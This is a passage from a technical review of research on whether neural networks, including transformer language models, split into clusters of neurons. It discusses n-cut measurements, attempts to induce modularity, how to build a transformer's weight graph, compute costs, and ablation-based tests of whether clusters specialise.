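Filan and colleagues also tried to produce clusters on purpose. Their first method uses the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, the matrix behind spectral clustering. If a graph consists of k separate pieces, its k smallest eigenvalues are zero. The Cheeger inequalities show that if the kth eigenvalue is small, the graph can still be divided well into k groups, even if some connections remain between them. In the four-neuron network described earlier, the second eigenvalue is 0.2, and it would drop to zero if the two weak weights were removed.

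Training can therefore encourage clusterability by adding these eigenvalues to the loss. This requires the derivative of each eigenvalue with respect to each weight. For a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues, the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to the matrix is uuᵀ, where u is the matching unit eigenvector. The normalised Laplacian isn't symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix I − D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2). The chain rule then gives the derivative for each weight.

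The researchers penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues while training small perceptrons, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They kept the networks small because the eigenvalue calculations were slow, and discovered only when the paper was nearly ready that a coding problem caused most of the slowness. The table shows averages over ten networks of each kind.

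| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled controls | Networks below all 50 controls | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.020 | 10.035 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalised networks are more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy. The relative claim is wrong for the networks before pruning. The penalty lowered their average n-cut from 10.020 to 8.93, but the average for the controls, which are random arrangements of the same weights, fell even further, to 8.14. The penalised networks were therefore less clusterable than their controls. The penalty had changed the sizes of the weights in a way that makes almost any arrangement of them easier to divide.

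After pruning, the penalty widened the gap in n-cut between trained networks and controls from 0.32 to 0.80, although about 70 per cent of the drop in n-cut also appeared in the controls. The penalty also increased errors on test images by more than half, from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent.

The second method takes less computation and worked better. Before training, the researchers randomly gave each hidden neuron in a perceptron one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average weight size the same. About 46 per cent of the weight between hidden layers then connected neurons with the same tag, instead of the usual 10 per cent. They then trained the networks as normal. All 20 measurements on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST passed, and test accuracy did not fall. After pruning, the MNIST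 networks averaged 5.750, against 9.200 for their shuffled controls, which means the share of weight leaving its group was 29 percentage points lower.

Ordinary perceptrons, with an n-cut of 8.88, solve MNIST just as well as those with planted clusters. Training can therefore find either clustered or unclustered solutions, depending heavily on the starting weights. The experiment shows that planted clusters can survive training, but not that training creates them.

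In convolutional networks, the groups set at initialisation mostly did not survive training. Filan and colleagues used weaker factors, 0.8 and 2.8, which put about 28 per cent of the weight inside groups at the start. After small networks had trained on MNIST, only about 12 per cent was inside the groups the algorithm found. All ten unpruned networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST still scored lower than all their controls, by about one percentage point, but none did after pruning. No VGG network scored lower than all its controls, before or after pruning. The researchers report that they failed to induce clusterability in convolutional networks by either method. The initialisation might have worked better with the stronger factors they used for perceptrons.

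Other papers draw more directly on the idea of penalizing connections. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) adds a penalty for the length of each connection, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* applies a similar penalty to reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues conjecture that artificial networks are less modular than brains because swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the training loss nor the usual penalties. This explains why modules would be hard to see in a diagram of an ordinary network, where related neurons could sit anywhere in a layer. But swapping neurons doesn't change the n-cut either, so it can't explain why the n-cut would be high.

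### Language models under pressure

In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) try to make language models cluster. They take one weight matrix at a time and divide the neurons on each side of it into k groups. They measure clustering with C, the sum of the squared weights between neurons in the same group divided by the sum of all the squared weights. Squaring makes large weights count for more than they do in n-cut. A perfectly clustered matrix has a C of 1, and a random division into equal groups gives a C of about 1/k.

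Ordinary training produced little clustering by this measure. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a version of spectral clustering with two groups reached a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Results were similar for Pythia-70m, a small language model. The 0.6 may overstate the clustering, because the same algorithm would probably score above 0.5 on a shuffled matrix.

Golechha and colleagues then added C to the training objective, to be increased while prediction errors were reduced. They divided each layer into four equal blocks, without first looking for natural groups, and trained the network to keep its strong weights inside the blocks. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock) perfectly with every component completely clustered. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models this way on Wikipedia text,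 and Google's language model Gemma on chemistry questions, though Gemma's performance got worse.

Inducing modules tells us little about ordinary training, because the same kinds of network can be almost fully clustered when the objective rewards clustering and barely clustered when it doesn't. Success shows that a clustered solution exists and that training can reach it with acceptable trade-offs. It doesn't show that ordinary training would reach it, and researchers add the extra pressure because they doubt that it does. When the objective includes the clusterability measure itself, training will improve the score in whatever way is easiest, as happened with the eigenvalue penalty before pruning, so a good score is then weak evidence of anything else.

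The induced modules did not specialise more than arbitrary blocks of ordinary networks. Golechha and colleagues tested this by switching off one module at a time, and then all modules except one. In the CIFAR-10 network, one module was both necessary and sufficient for recognising lorries, but blocks of an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, they found hardly any specialisation by type of chemistry question, with or without the extra pressure to form modules.

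GPT-2's results are harder to interpret. For about 80 per cent of examples, no single module of the clustered model could predict the right answer, and single blocks of the ordinary model did much better. When any module could predict the answer alone, usually only one or two of the four could, whereas three or four blocks of the ordinary model often could. Golechha and colleagues interpret this as some specialisation on particular examples, but it could also mean that each module had become less capable by itself.

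Clustering did reduce the number of parameters a network needed for each class, which was the one benefit the researchers found. For each CIFAR-10 class, they removed every connection the network could do without and counted the remaining parameters. Ordinary networks needed 61 per cent more parameters on average than clustered ones. The connections between modules made up less than 0.4 per cent of the network, so their removal can't account for the difference. The researchers measured this only in simple image networks because the procedure takes a lot of computation.

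In an earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reported the more positive result that clusters learned separate, smaller circuits for different CIFAR-10 classes. They withdrew it in July 2025, explaining that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques did not scale well. The 2025 results are therefore better evidence on whether clusters bring specialisation.

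Designers can also build the divisions in before training. *Branch Specialization* discusses networks with branches, which are sequences of layers that temporarily can't access information in parallel sequences. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural Representation* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2025) reorganises language models around groups of neurons, and calculates the weights from a few learned numbers per neuron instead of learning each weight separately. In such designs, some of the weight graph's structure would come from the designer, and shuffling weights across the boundaries would destroy that structure.

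Mixtures of experts, the most common case in current language models, split a layer into blocks of neurons called experts and usually send each input through only a few of them. Developers adopted this design mainly for efficiency, but they can also train experts for particular roles. Han and colleagues report that AlKhamissi and colleagues (2026) trained experts to specialise in ways modelled on the brain, and that this made the model easier to interpret and steer while preserving its reasoning performance.

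Specialised modules may still depend on one another. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) made modules compete during training on two sets of photographs, ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, without assigning any module a specialty. Modules specialised under both sparse and dense versions of the training, but only the sparse version produced modules that worked on their own. Modules from the dense version relied on each other, so removing one could damage the abilities of the rest.

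## Building the weight graph of a transformer

The edges in the 2021 graphs came from weights that directly connect two neurons. A transformer's feed-forward neurons affect later layers only through the residual stream, so researchers have to work out the edges between neurons before clustering them.

### Edges through the residual stream

A feed-forward neuron has an input vector r and an output vector w, each with as many entries as the residual stream. Its activation is a simple function of the dot product of r with the stream (the sum of the products of matching entries). The neuron multiplies w by this activation and adds the result to the stream. If neuron i is in an earlier layer than neuron j, the strength of its direct effect on j depends on rⱼ · wᵢ, which researchers call a virtual weight. For example, if wᵢ = (1, 0, 2) and rⱼ = (3, 1, −1), the virtual weight is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. The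 absolute value of a virtual weight is the closest equivalent to an edge weight in the 2021 graphs.

The residual stream carries each layer's output forward to all later layers, so a neuron has a virtual weight to every neuron in every later layer. OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, which gives 66 pairs of layers and about 623 million edges. The MNIST perceptrons had about 400,000 edges before pruning.

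Hod and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in image classifiers with skip connections, where several layers read the same channel. They counted the channel as a separate neuron for each of those layers. In OPT-125M, that rule would turn every first-layer neuron into eleven nodes, and the algorithm could put each one in a different group.

A graph with the stream's coordinates as nodes and the model's own weights as edges would be simpler, but it can link neurons that don't affect each other. If one neuron writes (1, 1) and another reads (1, −1), their virtual weight is zero, yet both have strong edges to the same two coordinates and would probably end up in one group. The coordinates are also partly arbitrary. In many current models, rotating the stream, together with every vector that reads from it or writes to it, changes the edges of the coordinate graph but not the virtual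 weights or the model's outputs. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses stream coordinates as nodes, but joins them by how their activations correlate, so its communities are not evidence about wiring.

Virtual weights pose a different problem because almost none of them are zero. In OPT-125M's 768-dimensional residual stream, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029. A first-layer neuron can connect to 33,792 neurons in later layers, so if all the vectors had length 1, chance alignment alone would give it a total connection strength of about 970. Twenty real connections with a cosine of 0.5 would add only 10. Even if all twenty stayed inside the neuron's group, they would lower the share of its weight leaving the group by only about one percentage point. A transformer could therefore contain many well-separated circuits and still have an n-cut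 close to that of a random graph. Removing weak edges would help, but the tester would have to choose a cut-off in advance and apply it to the shuffled controls as well.

### Attention heads

Filan writes that it is "not obvious" how to turn an attention layer into a meaningful weighted graph, or how to represent computation over many tokens without repeating the same layers for each one. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 forum post, dropped graph measures for a similar reason. The graph's size would depend on the length of the text, and with a single token, all attention would go to that token.

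The 2021 work had already solved part of this problem for images. Although a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image, its graph has only one node per channel. A transformer's graph can likewise have one node per neuron or head, regardless of the text's length. Such a graph does not separate effects within a position from effects across positions.

Leaving out the attention heads would lose more information, because a graph of only the feed-forward neurons describes what a transformer does with each token separately. It would miss any cluster whose neurons are connected mainly through the heads.

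*The Communication Map of a Transformer* includes heads by giving every pair of components a coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier component writes to the stream, R is the matrix through which the later one reads from it, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the write vector w and the read vector r. If either matrix is rotated at random, C² averages exactly 1/d for every kind of component, where d is the size of the stream, so heads and neurons can share one scale.

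Attention heads are hard to represent in a graph with one edge per pair of nodes. A head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them, so one head can affect another through the second head's queries, keys or values. The communication map keeps a separate score for each, but n-cut takes a single weight per edge, and adding the scores treats a change in which positions a head attends to as equivalent to a change in what it copies. Splitting a head into smaller nodes doesn't help, because its internal coordinates are as arbitrary as the residual stream's.

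OPT-125M also has far fewer attention heads (144) than feed-forward neurons (36,864). If each head counts as one node and all edges share one scale, the heads will hardly affect the n-cut, even though each one handles 64 dimensions.

### Gated layers, normalisation and embeddings

Many recent language models, including the Llama family, use gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron has two input vectors. The neuron takes the dot product of each vector with the residual stream, passes one result (the gate) through a smooth function, and multiplies the output by the other result. An earlier neuron can therefore switch a later one on or off through the gate, or change the signal that passes when it is on. A graph that uses only one input vector misses one of these effects. Adding the absolute values of the two virtual weights includes both effects, but the vector with larger weights will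 dominate the sum.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) avoids this by giving each edge a type as well as a weight. In this graph, the architecture alone determines the nodes, the edge types and which nodes are joined, and training sets only the weights. Any clusters caused by the pattern of connections would therefore also appear in an untrained copy. A tester who merges the types to calculate n-cut should still shuffle each type separately, or the controls will mix weights with different functions.

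Before each layer reads the stream, normalisation divides the stream by its current size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains are easy to include, because multiplying them into the input vectors gives exactly the same result. The division is harder to include, because the size of the stream depends on the text. Batch normalisation stores a running estimate of the spread of each channel, which Filan and colleagues could use to correct the weights, but a transformer stores nothing similar. The stream usually grows as layers add to it, so an early neuron's contribution is a smaller part of what late layers read than its virtual weight suggests. A tester can measure the average size at each layer and correct for it, but then the graph no longer comes from the weights alone.

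The embedding matrix turns each token into a vector at the start, and the unembedding matrix turns the final stream into a score for each possible next token. If each token were a node, GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would outnumber the 36,864 neurons in its smallest version, and the n-cut might reflect groups of words more than groups of neurons. The communication map instead treats each matrix as a single component. The 2021 work includes inputs and outputs in its perceptron graphs but not in its convolutional graphs, so it gives no consistent rule to follow.

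### Rescaling

Rescaling the weights around a ReLU neuron can create clusters without changing what the network computes, as the earlier example with six neurons showed. A network of five neurons shows how a tester can prevent this. Input x1 feeds hidden neuron h1, input x2 feeds h2, and both hidden neurons feed output y. All four weights are 1. Suppose the groups are {x1, h1} and {x2, h2, y}. Their volumes are 3 and 5, and one edge of weight 1 joins them:

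n-cut = 1/3 + 1/5 ≈ 0.53

Now multiply h1's input weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10. The signal that reaches y is the same as before, but the edge between the groups is now only 0.1, and the volumes are 20.1 and 4.1:

n-cut = 0.1/20.1 + 0.1/4.1 ≈ 0.03

The n-cut has fallen by about 95 per cent.

When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clusterable, they prevented this by rescaling every hidden neuron after each training step. They multiplied the neuron's incoming weights and bias by a factor that made the square root of the sum of their squares equal √2, then divided its outgoing weights by the same factor so that the network still computed the same function. In the example, both versions then have incoming weights of √2 and outgoing weights of 1/√2, and both score about 0.34. The choice of √2 affects the score (a target of 1 would give 0.53 for both), so a tester has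 to use the same target throughout and rescale each control again after shuffling it.

The same method works for OPT's feed-forward layers, which use ReLU. GPT-2 uses a smooth alternative called GELU. Multiplying a GELU neuron's input by 10 does not multiply its output by exactly 10, so a tester can't rescale its input and output weights against each other without changing what the network computes. In a gated layer, a tester can rescale the ungated input vector against the output vector, but generally not the gate. Attention heads allow much more than rescaling, because the output matrix can undo any invertible mixing of a head's values. This mixing doesn't affect edges based on the product of the value and output matrices.

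Coupling coefficients remove all these differences of scale by dividing by the size of each vector or matrix. But this makes a neuron with almost no effect on the stream count as much as one with a large effect. Where the network allows it, scaling only the input vectors to a standard size and adjusting the output vectors to match would preserve the difference in their effects.

### Whether neurons are the right nodes

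Even a carefully built graph could miss modules if its nodes are the wrong units. A network can represent more features, such as whether the text is in French, than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, so several can share the same neurons with little interference. One neuron may then respond to both French text and lists of dates.

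Suppose a network has two sets of features, A and B. Features in A affect only other features in A, with equal strength, and the same is true of B. A graph of the features can be split into A and B with an n-cut of 0. But if every neuron carries one feature from each set, the weight between any two connected neurons includes one connection from A and one from B. All edges in the neuron graph then have equal weight, and any split that halves every layer cuts half the total weight, so no clustering algorithm could recover the two sets from that graph.

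Filan suggests two other kinds of node. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for a better set of directions in the activations, and sparse autoencoders learn a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Nodes could also come from parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simpler components that add up to the original network. No published study appears to have clustered autoencoder features or parameter components by their weights and compared the result with shuffled controls.

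Using learned features as nodes instead of neurons would not automatically give a cleaner graph. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), researchers replaced the feed-forward neurons of a one-layer transformer with 4,096 learned features. They calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. They then measured whether removing a weight made the model's predictions better or worse.

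The size of a weight was a poor guide to its usefulness, because helpful and harmful weights appeared at all sizes. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. All features share one narrow stream, so strong connections can arise just because their directions overlap. Another feature, active on new lines, had its largest positive weights from positions in the text, but a second route through attention nearly cancelled them, leaving an almost constant input. A graph based on absolute weights would treat both routes as strong connections. For a feature active on Chinese text, however, the largest weights were helpful and predicted parts of Chinese characters.

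The researchers also scored each weight by how much it changed the model's output probabilities. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the lowest scores barely affected performance. A graph built from the remaining weights would contain much less noise, but its clusters would partly reflect the text used to compute the scores, which was about 537 million tokens long.

Neurons may still be adequate nodes for some behaviours. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* found groups of at most 128 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that passed tests of necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of held-out prompts. Those behaviours would be a reasonable place to look for clusters of neurons in the weights, if such clusters exist.

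### What a large model would cost

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 80 layers with 28,672 feed-forward neurons each, or about 2.3 million neurons in total. A graph connecting each neuron to every neuron in the other layers would have 2.6 trillion edges across 3,160 pairs of layers. Storing each edge in two bytes would take 5.2 terabytes, enough to fill 65 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

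Spectral clustering finds eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying the edge matrix by a vector, so it doesn't need the whole graph in memory. If edges could keep their signs, each multiplication would take much less computation. The matrix of virtual weights is the product of two much thinner matrices, one of input vectors and one of output vectors, and the vector could be multiplied by each in turn. One pass through the 70-billion-parameter model would then take about 75 billion multiplications.

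N-cut requires nonnegative edge weights. Taking the absolute value of each dot product meets this requirement but rules out this shortcut, because a program then has to calculate every edge separately. That takes about 21 quadrillion multiplications per pass. The program can calculate the edges in blocks and discard each block after use. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, one pass would take just under two minutes. If clustering took 200 passes, one graph would take about six hours. The original graph and 100 shuffled controls would take about 25 days on one GPU, or nine hours on 64.

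These figures assume very efficient code. Computing the communication map of Pythia-6.9B, which covers 130 billion pairs of components, took 11 minutes on one consumer GPU. At the same rate, a single pass through the larger model would take about seven hours.

Squaring the virtual weights instead of taking their absolute values would require about one thirty-fifth as many multiplications. The sum of (rⱼ · w)² over all the neurons in a layer equals wᵀGw, where G is the sum of the matrices rⱼrⱼᵀ, so a program can calculate G once and use it for every w. A weighted version of the same sum works for the passes in spectral clustering. However, squaring would change the measure, because it makes strong edges count for more.

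The compute needed for the controls depends on what the tester shuffles. Shuffling the entries of the input and output vectors, as the 2021 work did with the weights of perceptrons, takes little compute and still produces a possible transformer. Shuffling the finished edges, as the same work did for convolutional networks, would create graphs that no transformer of that size could have, because the residual stream is much narrower than the layers and so limits the rank of every signed matrix of virtual weights. A trained model might then differ from its controls simply because it has a residual stream.

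Another control, based on the null model in the communication map, could apply the same random rotation to all the output vectors of a layer. This preserves their lengths and the angles between them but destroys their alignment with later layers. Duplicate neurons would remain duplicates, so the control would show whether duplication alone is enough to produce a low n-cut.

### Published measurements

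*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* doesn't calculate n-cut, so it isn't a direct test of the wiring claim. It first looks for a bottleneck in OPT-125M, on the theory that modules should pass short summaries to one another. This approach fails because the residual stream carries the input past every layer, so no layer has to compress it. The paper then compares activations on ten texts and finds no strong evidence for or against modularity.

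*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) measures modularity in two graphs of attention heads, one for how heads build on each other's outputs and another for how they preserve information. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) presents a language model designed as a set of graphs over the same neurons, with separate graphs for excitatory and inhibitory connections. It reports that the network of neurons is highly modular.

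| Work | Network | Nodes | Measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | GPT-2 | Attention heads | Q of 0.283 | Chance level built into Q |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 | Attention heads | Modularity | Other models |
| Golechha and colleagues | Pythia-70m | Both sides of one weight matrix | C of about 0.6 with two groups | 0.5 for a random division |
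| *The Dragon Hatchling* | Its own design | Neurons | Modularity | Random graphs and random low-rank products |

None of these compares the n-cut of a transformer's neurons with the n-cuts of shuffled copies, as the 2021 test would. No other published work appears to do so either.

The communication map comes closest for an ordinary transformer. It calculates the couplings between neurons as well as heads, but groups only the heads. Compared with random rotations, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs are aligned much more or much less than chance, so training has clearly arranged the connections. That doesn't show that the heads divide into groups, since a graph can have many unusually strong edges and no good place to cut it. Ablation gives the communities some support. One of them contains all five of GPT-2's known induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed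 it earlier, and removing that community reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7 per cent.

*The Dragon Hatchling* has the most suitable controls, which are random low-rank products. The trained version of the model stores each graph as a product of two thin matrices, so these controls show how much modularity that form produces without training. But the model was designed as a network of locally connected neurons, and the result may not carry over to standard transformers.

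Memory and computing time don't explain why no one has published the test for a small model. The neuron graph of the smallest GPT-2 would take about 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes per edge, and calculating every coupling in that model for the communication map took 15 seconds.

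## Checking that clusters have a function

Even if GPT-2's neurons divided into groups more cleanly than those of shuffled copies, that would support only the claim about wiring. A researcher would still have to test whether the groups do different work. Hod and colleagues developed such a test for image classifiers. It doesn't require a person to inspect the neurons, so it could also run on networks with thousands of groups.

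The test is based on an idealised modular network, in which each group of neurons performs one sub-task that no other group performs, and the overall task depends on every sub-task. Removing a group should therefore lower performance (importance), and the neurons within a group should respond to the same features of the input (coherence). Neither property identifies what a group does, so the test can only pick out groups that deserve a closer look.

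### Comparing clusters with random sets

The test starts with either the weight graph, which needs no data, or a graph that connects neurons whose activations are correlated, positively or negatively, across a set of images. Spectral clustering then divides the graph into 16 groups, or 32 for ImageNet networks. The researchers clustered either the whole network or one layer at a time, so the two types of graph give four versions of the test.

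Early and late layers do different things, so the researchers split each cluster by layer and tested every piece separately. They compared each piece with 19 random sets containing the same number of neurons from the same layer. They matched size and layer because removing more neurons usually does more damage, and some layers are more fragile than others.

A piece's importance is the accuracy lost on test images when all the weights into and out of it are set to zero. If accuracy falls from 98 to 95 per cent, the importance is 3 percentage points.

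Hod and colleagues measured coherence in three ways. The first is the image score. A program adjusts the pixels of a picture to excite the piece as strongly as possible, and the score is the total size of the neurons' activations. One picture can't strongly excite the whole piece if the neurons respond to incompatible patterns. The second is the class range, which is the largest loss of accuracy on any class after the piece is removed, minus the smallest. If removing a piece lowers accuracy by 12 points on lorries and 1 point on cats, and the other classes fall in between, the range is 11. The third is how confidently the network assigns the adjusted picture to a single class.

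### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

A piece and its 19 random sets can be ranked from 1 to 20, with 1 for the most important or coherent. Subtracting a half from the piece's rank and dividing by 20 gives a number p between 0.025 and 0.975. For a network with n pieces:

Fisher statistic = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

If the clusters were no better than random sets, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and the statistic would average 0.98. It reaches its maximum of 3.69 when every piece ranks first.

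Suppose a network has four pieces, which rank 1st, 2nd, 8th and 15th for importance. Their values of p are 0.025, 0.075, 0.375 and 0.725, so the Fisher statistic is (3.69 + 2.59 + 0.98 + 0.32)/4, or about 1.90. That is almost twice the chance value, but with only four pieces the p-value is about 0.06, which is not convincing. With 40 pieces, the same average would give a p-value below 0.00001.

The effect measure is 2x/(x + m), where x is the piece's score and m is the mean score of its random sets. If removing a piece lowers accuracy by 3 points and removing a random set lowers it by 2 on average, the effect measure is 6/5, or 1.2. If x equals m, the effect measure is 1, and its maximum is 2. The researchers average the effect measure over all the pieces.

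The two numbers can disagree because the logarithm gives most weight to the top ranks. If 40 per cent of a network's pieces ranked above all their random sets and the other 60 per cent ranked below all of theirs, the Fisher statistic would still be about 1.49. Hod and colleagues count such a result as positive because some of the groups are specialised, even if the typical group is not.

An average effect measure slightly below 1 is also weaker evidence against specialisation than it seems, because even random sets can average less than 1. Suppose removing a random set lowers performance by either 1 or 3 points, equally often. Relative to the mean drop of 2 points, these drops give effect measures of 0.67 and 1.2, which average 0.93.

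### Results for image classifiers

The table shows the results of clustering each whole network at once. Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each of the first three networks and used one existing copy of each of the others. They did not run the removal test on VGG-19 or the image-score test on ResNet-18.

| Network | Graph | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: effect measure | Image score: Fisher statistic | Image score: effect measure |
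|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | Activations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
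| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Activations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Activations | – | – | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Activations | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – |

Across all four versions, clusters were highly important more often than chance would predict in 19 of 20 tests. But the average effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five of the 20, four of them on VGG-16. The highest average, 1.21, corresponds to a piece that does about 50 per cent more damage than the average random set.

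The image score was significantly higher than chance in 15 of 20 tests. Hod and colleagues call their clusters "reliably coherent" on this measure, but the small convolutional networks failed all four tests. Most of the differences were small. An effect measure of 1.04 means that a picture excites the cluster only about 8 per cent more strongly than it excites a random set.

The clusters did not match the classes. Class range was significant in only two of 20 tests, and confidence in a single class was significant in at most four. On VGG-16, the Fisher statistics for class range were between 0.49 and 0.70, well below chance, so removing a cluster harmed the classes more evenly than removing a random set did. This could happen if a cluster detects something that many classes share, such as fur or wheels.

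One of the two positive results for class range is hard to interpret. When the researchers clustered all layers of the CIFAR-10 networks at once by weights, the Fisher statistic was 2.12 but the effect measure was 0.41. To produce both numbers, many pieces would have to rank near the top while having a much smaller range than the average random set. That is possible if a few random sets had very large ranges, or if the ranking counted ties at zero in the clusters' favour.

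Hod and colleagues also found some evidence for Filan and colleagues' hypothesis that perceptrons adding two digits process them in separate clusters. They drew pictures of what the first-layer clusters respond to. As the hypothesis predicts, almost all the clusters favoured one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random sets of neurons. This evidence covers only the first layer and includes no numerical test.

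Clustering by weights worked about as well overall as clustering by activations, which surprised the researchers because the weight graph contains no information about how the network behaves on real images. The exception was the image score on CIFAR-10, where activation-based clusters had Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67. Weight-based clusters had 1.46 when the whole network was clustered and 1.00, about chance, when each layer was clustered separately. For importance, though, nothing suggests that a tester needs data to find the clusters. This is encouraging for language models, because the choice of text would then affect only the check and not the clusters.

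Later summaries by some of the same researchers differ in how much they claim. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Filan says in his dissertation that clustering finds important and coherent groups, "although not all groups of neurons found are so". His qualified claim fits the tables better.

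### How the check can mislead

Redundancy can hide a module. If two groups can both recognise wheels, removing either one may not reduce accuracy, so both will seem unimportant. A tester could find such a pair by removing two groups at a time, but with 200 groups there are 19,900 pairs to test.

Accuracy can also miss a group that only makes small corrections. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) clusters the neurons of a network trained on modular addition. Two of the clusters consist of four "fine tuning" neurons each, and deleting either cluster barely changes accuracy. Measuring the loss would detect some effects that accuracy misses, because the loss also depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer.

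Redundancy inside a cluster has the opposite effect. If a cluster consists of five copies of one neuron, deleting the cluster removes every copy, while deleting an equally large random set of neurons usually leaves some. The cluster will look important and coherent even though it does no more than a single neuron.

Hod and colleagues tried to rule this out by training CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or weight decay, which should leave fewer copies. They report that the clusters in these networks were more important and coherent on many measures. The effect measures support this for importance, but the Fisher statistic for weight-based clusters fell from 1.50 to 1.27 when the whole network was clustered, and from 1.15 to 0.94, slightly below chance, when each layer was clustered separately. The image scores can't be used to check the claim, because the published figures for these networks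 repeat the removal results almost digit for digit, probably through a copying error. Copies may therefore explain part of the result for weight-based clusters.

The random sets also match a piece only in size and layer. If a piece's neurons have unusually large weights, removing them could do more damage than removing a random set, and they could produce larger activations, even if they have nothing else in common. Unequal connection strengths cause the same problem for shuffled controls. Random sets with similar total connection strengths would be a fairer comparison.

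Removing a neuron by setting its activation to zero can change the network's answers even if the neuron carries almost no information. Suppose its activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1. Later layers have adjusted to receiving about 5, so zero could disrupt them. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem, but the average may be a value that later layers have never received. For example, a neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 10 could have an average of 5.

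Han and colleagues instead replace each activation with its value on a contrasting input, so every value is one the neuron really produces, though a combination of such values may still be unusual. They compared this method with zeros and averages on one language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and found the same overall pattern with all three. The contrasting input did the most damage, which they expected because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Agreement between the three methods makes it less likely that unnatural activations explain a result, so any new test should use at least two of them.

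Damage to one ability doesn't show that a group of neurons is specific to that ability either. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) removed neurons in Llama associated with knowledge, and every other ability it measured suffered too. Removal can also improve performance. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, removing neurons associated with particular musical genres improved the model's recognition of country and pop, while removing the same number of random neurons had no effect. If a tester reports only overall accuracy, gains like these can mask losses elsewhere.

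Coherence is a partly circular test for neurons grouped by activation. If neurons are grouped because they respond to the same pictures, we should expect that one picture can excite them all. The high image scores on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence that the groups do anything distinctive. Weight-based clusters have a milder version of this problem, since neurons with strong connections to the same inputs tend to respond alike.

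The p-values, one of which is 8 × 10⁻¹²¹, also deserve caution because the calculation assumes that the pieces are independent, and pieces of the same network are not. The test also cannot single out a particular cluster with much confidence. With only 19 random sets, one piece in 20 would rank first by chance, or about ten in a network with 192 pieces. Limiting the chance of any false alarm among those 192 to 5 per cent would require at least 3,839 random sets for each piece, using the simplest correction for multiple tests.

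### Different measures find different groups

Hod and colleagues report separate totals for importance and coherence in each network. Their tables therefore don't show whether the important clusters are also the coherent ones, and there is reason to doubt that they are.

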